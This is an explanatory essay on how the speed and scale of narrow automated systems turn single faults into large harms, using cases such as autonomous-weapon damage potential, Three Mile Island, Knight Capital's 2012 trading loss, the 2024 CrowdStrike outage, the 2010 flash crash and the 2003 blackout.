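# Speed and scale as causes of harm from narrow automated systems in war and safety-critical work

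## How can a machine do serious harm when nobody intends it?

Automated systems route share trades, disconnect overloaded power lines, hold aircraft on course and sort radar tracks into friend and foe. Most of them are narrow, meaning that people use them for one bounded task and they have no aims beyond it. A narrow system can still ruin a firm or kill an aircrew when it fails, and much of the damage comes from speed and scale. The system may act faster than people can notice and stop it, and a single fault may repeat across many copies or decisions.

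The worry about speed predates most of the technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people may be unable to intervene in time in a machine they have built. A driver who wants to stop and has working brakes can still hit a wall if seeing it and reacting take longer than the distance allows. Wiener expected the same problem with machines that process data. People might understand what such a machine had done only long after it finished, when it was too late for criticism to help.

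An off switch prevents harm only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener wrote that when a machine handles data faster than its owners can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he gets no feedback about the position of his limbs.

Serious harm requires neither malice nor a clever machine. Wiener was writing when programs played amateur chess, and he thought machines could outpace people at a task without surpassing human intelligence in any way. Even a machine that takes months to do harm can be too fast if the person in charge learns of the problem too slowly. In his example of a bottle factory set to maximum output, the owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. Drawing partly on fables about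 magic, Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that they gave it the right purpose.

A general-purpose AI model given one bounded task raises the same problem. A language model may be able to draft contracts and write software, but it counts as a narrow system while its only job is to approve or block payments. Its broader abilities may help it handle unusual cases, but may also make its failures harder to foresee. The harm it can do before someone intervenes still depends on what it can affect and how quickly it acts.

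### What a person can do while the machine is working

Here, an automated system is any machine, simple or sophisticated, that carries out a task by itself once started, whether it follows fixed rules or a trained model. An autonomous weapon is an automated system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) distinguishes three forms of human control. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before each action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person intervenes. With the human out of the loop, nobody can watch and correct it while it acts. A thermostat in an empty house runs with the human out of the loop if the owner can't check on it until they get home. If the owner can watch and adjust it from a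 phone, there is a human on the loop, though the device has hardly changed.

These labels describe a formal arrangement, which can provide much less protection in practice than they suggest. A self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake has a human on the loop. Scharre thinks the controls add real safety when the car moves slowly under an attentive driver, but he calls them "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic. Approval in advance can also provide little protection because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. A supervisor often learns of a fault only from the first wrong action, and can then only limit how many more follow.

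Effective control also depends on prediction. Operators who know where a system will fail can keep it out of those situations. Otherwise, they have to catch the failure in time. Complexity makes failures harder to predict. According to figures Scharre cites, rigorous testing can in some cases reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest rate would leave about 2,000 errors. Trained models are also hard to predict because their mistakes can be very different from a person's. Scharre describes 2015 experiments in which image-recognition networks identified pictures resembling static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

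### Damage potential

Scharre uses the term damage potential for the harm a failing system can do before a person can correct or stop it. This depends partly on how hazardous the task and its setting are. A car is more dangerous than a toaster, and more dangerous in a crowded street than on a closed track. Damage potential also depends on how fast the system acts and on the time to corrective action, which runs from the start of the failure until someone has noticed it, decided what to do and stopped it. For weapons, the other factors are magazine depth, meaning the ammunition on board, and geographic reach, which affects how many wrong targets the weapon can encounter.

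He gives no formula. For a system that repeats one kind of action, though, the arithmetic is roughly

harm ≈ harm per wrong action × actions per minute × minutes to corrective action,

with the ammunition supply as a ceiling on the number of actions. Take a weapon that fires once a minute and that its operators need five minutes to stop. It makes five wrong attacks. At one shot a second it makes 300, if it carries that many rounds. With a human in the loop the count can stay at one, provided the person recognises the first mistake for what it is.

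Scharre's comparison of anti-radar weapons shows how much these factors matter, because the fault is the same in each weapon. Suppose the seeker, the part that finds and homes in on a radar, mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. If the weapon is a HARM, an American homing missile, an operator chooses a known or likely radar and fires, and the missile flies for about four and a half minutes. It can hit the wrong object only if that object is within the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. If it does, the operator has lost one missile and can decline to fire the next.

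The same seeker could do more harm on a reusable drone that hunts radars with no person approving its attacks, a design that was still hypothetical in 2016. The drone might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and roam thousands of miles, so it would pass far more objects that it could misidentify. After striking one, it would go on to another until it ran out of missiles. The only human decision would be to launch it, and that decision would cover the whole flight. Commanders could also send such a drone on patrol during a crisis, before anyone has fired, so the same fault could cause the first shot.

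Two intermediate weapons help show which feature causes the damage. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles for more than two and a half hours looking for a radar and then dives into it. It can destroy only one wrong object, but it has much longer than the HARM to find one, and operators may be unable to recall those already in the air. The other weapon is a drone that has the long reach of the autonomous version but radios each target back for approval. The approval step reduces its damage potential to about that of the HARM. So endurance and reach raise the odds of meeting a wrong target, while removing approval lets one misreading lead to a series of attacks. This is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the person approving the strike would see from the image that something was wrong.

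Beyond the damage a single machine could do, Scharre asks militaries to consider the aggregate damage potential of every system of the same type in operation at the time, because identical software is likely to contain identical flaws. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes many supposedly separate units fail together. This happened to eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment, when their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the interaction between the software and the date line, and a spare F-22 would have had the same flaw.

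Speed and scale can each cause harm alone. Even a single machine can do harm through speed if it does damage faster than people can correct it. Scale causes harm by repeating one error, even slowly. For example, a program that wrongly refuses a small share of benefit claims may run for years in every office that uses it. Speed and scale together are worse than either alone. A hundred copies of the weapon that fires once a minute would make 500 wrong attacks in the same five minutes. Stopping them will probably take longer than five minutes, since operators must first work out that scattered failures have a common cause and then reach every copy.

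### Tight coupling and the first 13 seconds at Three Mile Island

The way a system's parts connect can leave people too little time to intervene, even when no single part is especially fast. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, the organizational theorist Charles Perrow (1999) calls this tight coupling. Each step triggers the next with little slack, and the process cannot be paused for thought. The steps come in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the result, and spare supplies, equipment and staff are scarce. Designers must plan ways to recover from failures in advance, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled system.

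His leading case is the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Shortly after four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of its second reactor stopped. That water carries heat away from the reactor's coolant and becomes the steam that drives the turbine. Within two seconds a safety system had shut down the turbine. The coolant grew hotter and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds in, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve on each of their lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. At 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to shut, but it stuck open. The control panel showed only that the power to open the valve had gone off, so the operators thought the valve was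 closed.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, most of the automatic equipment did its own job correctly, but a valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped, over a third of what the system held. Large injection pumps came on automatically after two minutes and could have made up the loss, but the operators cut them back because a gauge suggested that the system held too much water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* records a partial meltdown, with no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

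The operators had more than two hours to stop this disaster, and a backup valve would have ended the leak, but they did not know about the leak. That puts them closer to Wiener's ataxia patient than to his driver. In the first 13 seconds, a run of automatic responses hid two faults, and more than a hundred alarms followed within minutes.

How much slack a plant has is partly a choice. In Perrow's earlier article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he notes that steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 in other designs. The operators found the closed emergency valves after eight minutes, too late for the one and in good time for the others. (In the event the delay did little beyond adding to the confusion.)

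The presidential commission that investigated the accident put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow thought this unfair, because cutting back the pumps could be seen as an error only once people knew what had been happening inside the reactor. Consultants to the regulator had likewise traced the human errors to poor equipment design, displays, procedures and training. Perrow argues more broadly that tight coupling becomes dangerous when combined with complexity, where parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. He calls accidents in such systems "normal" because the systems will eventually produce them. He is explicit that he does not mean they are frequent, so an engineer can use the theory to identify which systems are dangerous but not to estimate how often they will fail. He also accepts that people can make a system less tightly coupled, as he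 believes they did in air traffic control.

### People make mistakes too

To judge a machine fairly, we have to compare it with the people who would otherwise do the work. People misread instruments and shoot at their own side, and a machine may well do so less often. Scharre grants this for autonomous weapons but objects that human errors vary, whereas thousands of copies of a program can all make exactly the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

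An automated system that makes fewer mistakes than human operators may still do more harm if its mistakes happen all at once. Suppose a thousand operators each get one decision in a thousand wrong, independently. On average, one of them errs in each round of decisions, and the chance that ten or more err in the same round is about one in nine million. Now replace them with a thousand copies of a program with one flaw, which appears once in ten thousand rounds and affects every copy at once. Over the long run the program makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it makes them a thousand at a time. The program is the better choice if the harms simply add up, but it may be the worse one if a thousand losses at once would overwhelm rescuers, reserves or diplomats who could have handled them one at a time.

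However, human errors are not always independent, as Three Mile Island itself shows. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the injection pumps. Operators at Three Mile Island, with similar training and gauges, made the same mistake 18 months later. The Ohio reactor was running at only about nine percent of capacity, so its operators found the open valve before the core was damaged. Perrow recounts that engineers at the company that built both reactors then wrote memos urging it to warn its other customers, but it sent the warning only after Three Mile Island. The company had a year and a half to act, whereas a fault shared by machines that are all running at the same moment allows no such interval.

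## How does one fault become a large loss before anyone can stop it?

A weapon that misreads every target is a simple case. Most failing systems still get some of their actions right, and many run in several copies. Allowing for both turns Scharre's damage potential into a slightly longer multiplication:

loss ≈ copies × actions per minute × share of actions that are wrong × harm per wrong action × minutes to corrective action.

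Copies are the machines or running programs that contain the fault, and actions per minute is how fast each one acts. Harm per wrong action is an average, measured in dollars, lives or hours of lost service.

Suppose a bank runs 20 copies of a program that approves payments, and each copy handles 60 a minute. After a bad update, one payment in a hundred goes to a fraudster, and each of those payments is for $50. The bank loses $600 a minute, which adds up to $18,000 if staff stop the program after half an hour and $864,000 if they take a day.

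A faster system can take more wrong actions per minute, and a larger deployment has more copies taking them. More copies take longer to stop, although a failure in thousands of places at once is easy to notice. The harm from each wrong action depends mainly on the task.

An automated system can make fewer mistakes per action than a person and still make more per minute, because it works faster. A program that makes a tenth as many mistakes per payment as a clerk, but works a thousand times as fast, makes a hundred times as many per minute. A bank deciding whether to automate would care about mistakes per payment, but mistakes per minute determine how much can go wrong before anyone reacts.

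The share of wrong actions is also the hardest factor to estimate beforehand. A dormant fault can leave that share at zero for years, until one particular input triggers it and nearly every action is wrong. Tests that never include that input will miss the fault.

The thousandth wrong action often does more or less harm than the first, although the formula counts them equally. A firm that can absorb some losses may go bankrupt from slightly larger ones. Other firms' machines may also respond to the faulty one, as automated traders responded to one another in the "flash crash" of American share prices in 2010. In other cases the harm levels off. For example, a computer that has already crashed does no further damage by crashing again. The formula also overstates harm that people can undo. If the bank's program wrongly blocks a payment and staff release it the next morning, the customer may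 lose only a day.

### Speed: Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

On August 1, 2012, a fault in an automated order router cost the broker-dealer Knight Capital Americas more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The router, SMARS, took "parent" orders from the firm's other systems and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them.

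The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

The trouble began with Power Peg, a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything started the function after that, it would keep sending orders because the counter could no longer stop it.

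The old Power Peg code did not run for seven years. In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading program for small investors at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch on their new code, Knight's programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This would have been safe if the new code had replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers. Technicians installed it in stages from July 27, but one of them missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. Installing the code in stages gave little protection because the exchange's program opened only on August 1.

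That morning, Knight received warnings that could have prevented the loss. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails before the market opened at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders for every flagged order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per parent order and 1,500 a second.

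Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its loss on these positions averaged roughly $10 million per minute of the failure, but only about $115 per trade. A clerk who made one wrong trade a minute, at the same average loss per trade, would have lost about $5,000 in the time it took to stop the failure.

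Knight's loss averaged $10 million a minute, but it probably accelerated, because Knight's own trades moved the prices it was paying. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than 20 percent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than five percent. In 37 of those, they made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than ten percent. In a simple model, each share bought raises the price of the next by the same amount, so the total overpayment grows with the square of the number of shares. At a steady pace of trading, the first five minutes would then account for about $6 million of the loss and the last five for about $97 million. Real prices may respond less strongly, and the router's pace may have varied, but if each trade worsens the price of the next, each further minute of delay tends to cost more.

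Some of Knight's loss was a transfer to others. The SEC found that the price movements gave some investors worse prices than they would otherwise have had, and gave others better ones. The loss therefore shows what the fault did to Knight, but it is a poor measure of the harm to the market as a whole.

### Forty-five minutes of diagnosis

When the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At its average rate of growth, the position would have passed that limit in under a second. The monitoring screen did not display limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position had come from. The technology team searched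 for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market.

One repair meant to end the problem sooner made it worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is usually sensible when trouble follows an update, but here the new code had kept flagged orders from starting Power Peg, the old function. Without it, new flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too, and the number of faulty servers rose from one to as many as eight.

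Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trades whatever their cause, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that. Missing a server during the installation was an ordinary mistake, and the SEC thought a simple second check could have averted the whole event. The SEC also wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event."

### Scale: the CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024

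CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack. Part of the Windows version runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends small data files that describe new patterns of attack, so Falcon can look for them without a new version of the program. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines.

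CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch in a feature the company added in February 2024 to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every detection rule had a wildcard in the last field, meaning that any value would do, so the program never looked for the missing one. The company sent out four such rules between March 5 and April 24, and they worked as expected.

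On July 19 CrowdStrike released two more rules, and one of them required a specific value in field 21. The program tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had several safeguards, but none could have caught the fault, so having more than one added little protection. Its automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in field 21, and the rule it used for stress testing also matched any value there. A separate program checked each new file before release, but it compared the file with the definition that wrongly listed 21 inputs. The success of the March and April rules then made the company more confident.

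CrowdStrike sent new versions of the Falcon program to customers in stages, and customers could keep some machines a version or two behind. Neither safeguard applied to the data files. A hospital that delayed new versions could still receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else if its version was recent enough to have the feature. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). On average, more than 100,000 Windows machines a minute went down in that window, while Macs and Linux machines kept running.

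This was a common-mode failure across a software fleet, the kind of failure that can make a spare computer less useful than it seems. Suppose an emergency call centre has a main server and a spare, each of which is down for one hour in a thousand. If they fail independently, both are down at once for one hour in a million. But if one failure in twenty comes from something they share, such as a bad update, both are down for about one hour in 20,000, or fifty times as often. Adding a third server with the same software would hardly reduce that time.

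The 8.5 million affected machines were less than one percent of all those running Windows. Microsoft said the effects were wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Judging how much harm a fault can do therefore requires knowing what the affected machines are used for, as well as how many there are.

### Why withdrawal did not bring the machines back

After 78 minutes no new machines could receive the faulty file, but those that had crashed still had it on their disks. Because the kernel software loads early in startup, many crashed again before they could download the replacement. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than wireless and gave them a better chance of downloading the replacement in time. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. On encrypted machines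 this could also mean finding a recovery key.

CrowdStrike began offering automated repair methods on July 22. By the evening of July 29, more than ten days after the release, about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online, which is within normal week-to-week variation.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe how the faulty CrowdStrike update affected ECU Health, the nine-hospital system in North Carolina where they work. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. The first reports came in at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. At 4:45 staff told colleagues that the update was to blame, and at 5:30 they opened a command centre.

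Restarting fixed most of the machines, but 729 needed repair by hand. Many of the servers that delivered the hospitals' patient records load a clean copy of their software each time they start, so they only needed a restart once the corrected file was available. Nurses could keep giving medication using recently issued cell phones, many of which the update had not affected. The hospitals were also lucky that the failure happened at night, when fewer of the servers were in use. ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours and reports that it kept operating as usual.

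The wider effect on hospitals is harder to measure, since no public body tracks it. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked from outside every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded, and compared July 19 with the two weeks before. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. Of the 1,098 services that went down, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring fetuses. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

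In the scans of internet addresses, about 58 percent of the outages ended within six hours and about eight percent lasted more than 48. The study covered only hospitals that use one brand of records software. A service that stops responding to the internet may still work inside the building, and one that responds may have failed inside. Tully and colleagues measured how far the disruption spread but did not measure harm to patients.

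Equipment also failed at emergency call centres. Just after 1 a.m., dispatchers in New Hampshire could see 911 calls coming in but could not answer them. According to the New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications' *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024), a backup system was taking calls normally by 3:30, the main system was working again at about 4, and staff quickly returned the calls they had missed. Communications Daily (2024) reported that authorities in roughly half the states had heard of problems with dispatch computers, though an official of the association of state 911 administrators said calls were getting through.

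The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) shows how much the outage's effects varied. Call-takers in Phoenix wrote down callers' details by hand. In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the authorities gave the public other numbers to call. Staff could fall back on older methods partly because the telephone networks kept working.

### Stopping the fault and repairing the damage

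| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty copies | One server, later as many as eight | About 8.5 million machines |
| Wrong actions | Over 4 million trades | One crash per machine, repeated on many at restart |
| Time until the fault stopped | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Left to put right | About $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | Crashed machines, some needing repair by hand |

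At Knight the fault kept acting, so every minute mattered. If someone had disconnected the router five minutes after the opening, the firm would have avoided most of the loss. CrowdStrike's fault did its work on each machine almost at once. Withdrawing the file sooner would have spared machines that had not yet received it, but would have done nothing for a hospital whose computers crashed in the first minute. For that hospital, a better estimate is

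loss ≈ machines down × harm per machine per hour × hours to repair.

How long repairs take depends on things an off switch cannot change, such as how many technicians are available and whether staff can work on paper in the meantime. Some harm cannot be undone, however quickly the machines are running again. If a patient deteriorates while waiting for a scan, restoring the scan does not reverse the deterioration. Like Knight's router, an autonomous weapon with a faulty target-recognition program could repeat its error until someone stopped it, and nobody could undo the attacks it had already made.

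### A failure with no update to withdraw

Both companies had just changed something when their systems failed, which gave engineers a place to look. Engineers had no such clue in a more recent failure in Canada. On September 17, 2026, a platform run by the telephone company Bell stopped receiving emergency calls and passing them to local 911 centres. The outage lasted from 2:13 to 3:40 a.m. Central time (Kitching, 2026, *Software glitch caused multi-provincial 911 outage*). Bell told the regulator that the cause was "a latent software issue that triggered an unexpected condition" in parts of the network. It ruled out a cyberattack and said that no change to the system had set off the fault.

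The failure was so widespread because one platform served callers in several provinces, so a fault in one place could cut off people thousands of kilometres apart. Kitching counts five provinces, including Manitoba, while MobileSyrup's *Bell reveals cause behind 87-minute 911 outage across six provinces* (2026) gives six. The platform belongs to a newer, internet-based generation of 911 systems. The Congressional Research Service had noted in 2024 that linking call centres this way lets them back each other up but also brings new vulnerabilities.

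Automation meant to keep a service running can contain a dormant fault. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, traced its October 2025 outage to a timing error in the system that automatically updates its internet address records. The error left an empty record for a database service, and the automation failed to repair it.

Bell's outage lasted nine minutes longer than CrowdStrike's faulty file was in circulation, but the harm it caused is much harder to estimate. When an emergency call fails, the caller may ring again a little later, or an ambulance may come too late, so an average harm per call is of little use unless someone has traced the calls. The regulator's published version of Bell's report omits even the number of callers affected.

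## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

Knight's router and CrowdStrike's update each contained a fault that engineers could find and remove. Automated systems can also do damage when each works as its owners intended, because one system's output becomes another's input. Testing each system alone will not reveal the problem.

Suppose system A answers whatever it receives from system B with *a* times as much, and B answers A with *b* times as much. After *n* rounds, a starting quantity *x* has become

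x × (a × b)ⁿ.

The quantity grows if the product of the two factors is more than one and fades if it is less. One restrained system is therefore no guarantee of safety: factors of 1.5 and 0.8 multiply to 1.2, so the total still grows by a fifth each round. If more systems form the loop, all their factors go into the product. The loop time, meaning how long one full round takes, sets the speed. To grow *R*-fold takes

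loop time × ln R ÷ ln(a × b).

The quantity could be a price, a volume of orders or the number of disconnected power lines. In the hypothesised "flash war", it would be the force that automated units use against each other. In real cases the factors also change as the process continues, because traders run out of money and grids run out of connected lines, so the formula describes the early growth better than the end.

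### Two booksellers and a $23.7 million book

In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Eisen writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

The two sellers of new copies used programs to set their prices. The first priced its copy at 99.83 percent of the second's price, and the second priced its copy at about 127 percent of the first's, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Either rule can make sense alone. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin.

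The exact factors, 0.9983 and 1.270589, multiply to about 1.268, so the price doubled roughly every three rounds. From an assumed start of $35, it would reach $23.7 million in 57 rounds. That is 57 days at the programs' actual rate of one round a day, but less than a minute at one round a second.

The price rises that Eisen observed fit the rule closely. When his laboratory found the listings, the more expensive copy was priced at about $2.2 million. Ten rounds later, on April 18, it peaked at $23,698,655.93. Stopping the repricing ten rounds before the peak would have prevented more than 90 percent of the final price, whereas stopping ten rounds early in a 57-round failure that grows by the same amount each round would prevent only about 18 percent of the total harm.

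The first seller then cut its price to $106.23, and the other program followed with $134.97. This reset the loop but did not end it. If both rules had stayed in place, the price would have returned to its peak after 51 more rounds. Somebody had to change a factor or set a ceiling to stop the growth. The episode did little harm, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

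On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down that day, fell another five or six percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the event in a joint report, which is part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large fund began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. E-mini futures are contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the fund's program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes. The fund had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of similar size, using a method that also considered price and time.

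The first buyers included high-frequency firms, whose programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. These firms soon began selling, largely to one another because there were few other buyers. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

Those resales counted as volume, and the fund's program sold more when volume rose. Suppose each contract it sold led to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would respond by selling 0.09 × *k* more, so its sales would keep growing if *k* exceeded about 11. If *k* were five, they would settle at 1.8 times what they would otherwise have been. The joint report does not estimate *k*, but it concludes that the program sold faster as volume rose, before the market had absorbed its earlier orders. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC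 Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the report's lesson that high volume is not necessarily a sign of liquidity, the ability to trade without moving the price much.

By then, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than one percent of their level that morning. At about 2:45:28, the price fell 12.75 points, about 1.2 percent, in half a second. The exchange's owner told the SEC that the price fell the last six points in five milliseconds, on the sale of about 400 contracts through stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a preset level. A safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price rose more than 40 points.

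In its response to the joint report, CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The timing supports this, though we can't know what would have happened without the pause. The fund's program was still selling when the recovery began, so the market could recover without anyone switching the program off.

A pause in one market did not protect the others. Many firms' programs had stopped trading shares because prices had moved past their own safety thresholds, as WatersTechnology recounts. That was prudent for each firm, but together they took away most of the buyers. Some sell orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10, but orders went to other venues, and at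 2:47:54 a share sold for one cent. By that time, CME Group notes, the E-mini was already rallying. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices. (Market-wide circuit breakers, which regulators tightened afterwards, try to close this gap.)

### The dispute over what caused it

CME Group rejected the emphasis on the fund's order, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of that day's E-mini volume and that more than half of them were sold while the price was rising. But the order's share of the day's trading matters less than its effect in the 13 minutes before the pause, when the program sold about 35,000 contracts into a market with few buyers who would hold on to them.

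Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used records that identify the account behind each trade and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. This counts against the idea that their programs malfunctioned or switched to trading against the market. We would also expect this pattern from a feedback loop, which can occur without any participant behaving unusually.

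*The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) puts more weight on liquidity. It argues that firms that normally stand ready to buy had been losing money to better-informed traders for hours, and that the market became fragile when they withdrew. It also proposes a warning measure based on the imbalance between buying and selling. *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014) replies that this measure peaked only after the crash. That weakens the case for using it as a warning, but thin liquidity may still have contributed to the crash.

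In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC alleged that his orders at times made up more than a fifth of the visible E-mini sell orders on the day of the Flash Crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. It is doubtful that he caused the crash, because his program stopped at about 2:40 p.m., minutes before the steepest fall, and he had used the technique on many other days without a crash. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2017) concluded that spoofing was highly unlikely to have been the cause, and that the state of the market and the large sale were together enough to produce the crash.

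These explanations are more compatible than they seem. A feedback loop needs a trigger, but the trigger's effect will fade in a market with plenty of buyers. The large sale is the best-supported trigger, and the shortage of buyers explains why its effect was so large.

### Price spikes too fast for people

The flash crash took minutes. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) looked for much shorter events in American share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. They counted a crash or spike when a price moved at least ten times in a row in one direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about 14 per trading day across the whole market. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that the king is in check.

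Nobody could have intervened during such an event, but that doesn't mean programs were reacting to one another, because a single large order can use up all the available bids just as quickly. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed many of these events to orders of this kind, which American rules let traders send to one exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. The count is good evidence that markets often move faster than people can respond, but weak evidence of how often feedback causes these events.

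### Protective devices: the blackout of August 14, 2003

Power grids depend on relays, devices that disconnect, or "trip", a line or generator when its electrical readings suggest danger. Each relay protects its own equipment, sometimes in ways that harm the rest of the grid. On August 14, 2003, a cascade of trips left an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Ontario without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion.

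A common type of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit makes the current high and the voltage low, so the ratio drops and the relay trips the line. But a badly overloaded line can give a similar reading. If the voltage falls by a tenth while the current doubles, the ratio falls to 45 percent of normal. Once that line trips, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. In the feedback rule, the factor here is the average number of further trips each trip causes.

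The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had plenty of time at first. Their control room's alarm system failed at 2:14 p.m. Starting at 3:05, three of the company's main lines touched trees and tripped within 40 minutes. Other companies phoned to report signs of trouble. A FirstEnergy executive later told investigators that the operators presumably could have calculated what losing another line would do, but he saw no sign that they had.

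The Task Force found that the cascade could have been averted until 4:05:57, when the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, nearly two hours after the alarms failed. It concluded that the blackout would not have happened if operators or automatic equipment had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then. That would have meant deliberately cutting off many customers, which is a hard choice for operators who do not know how serious the problem is.

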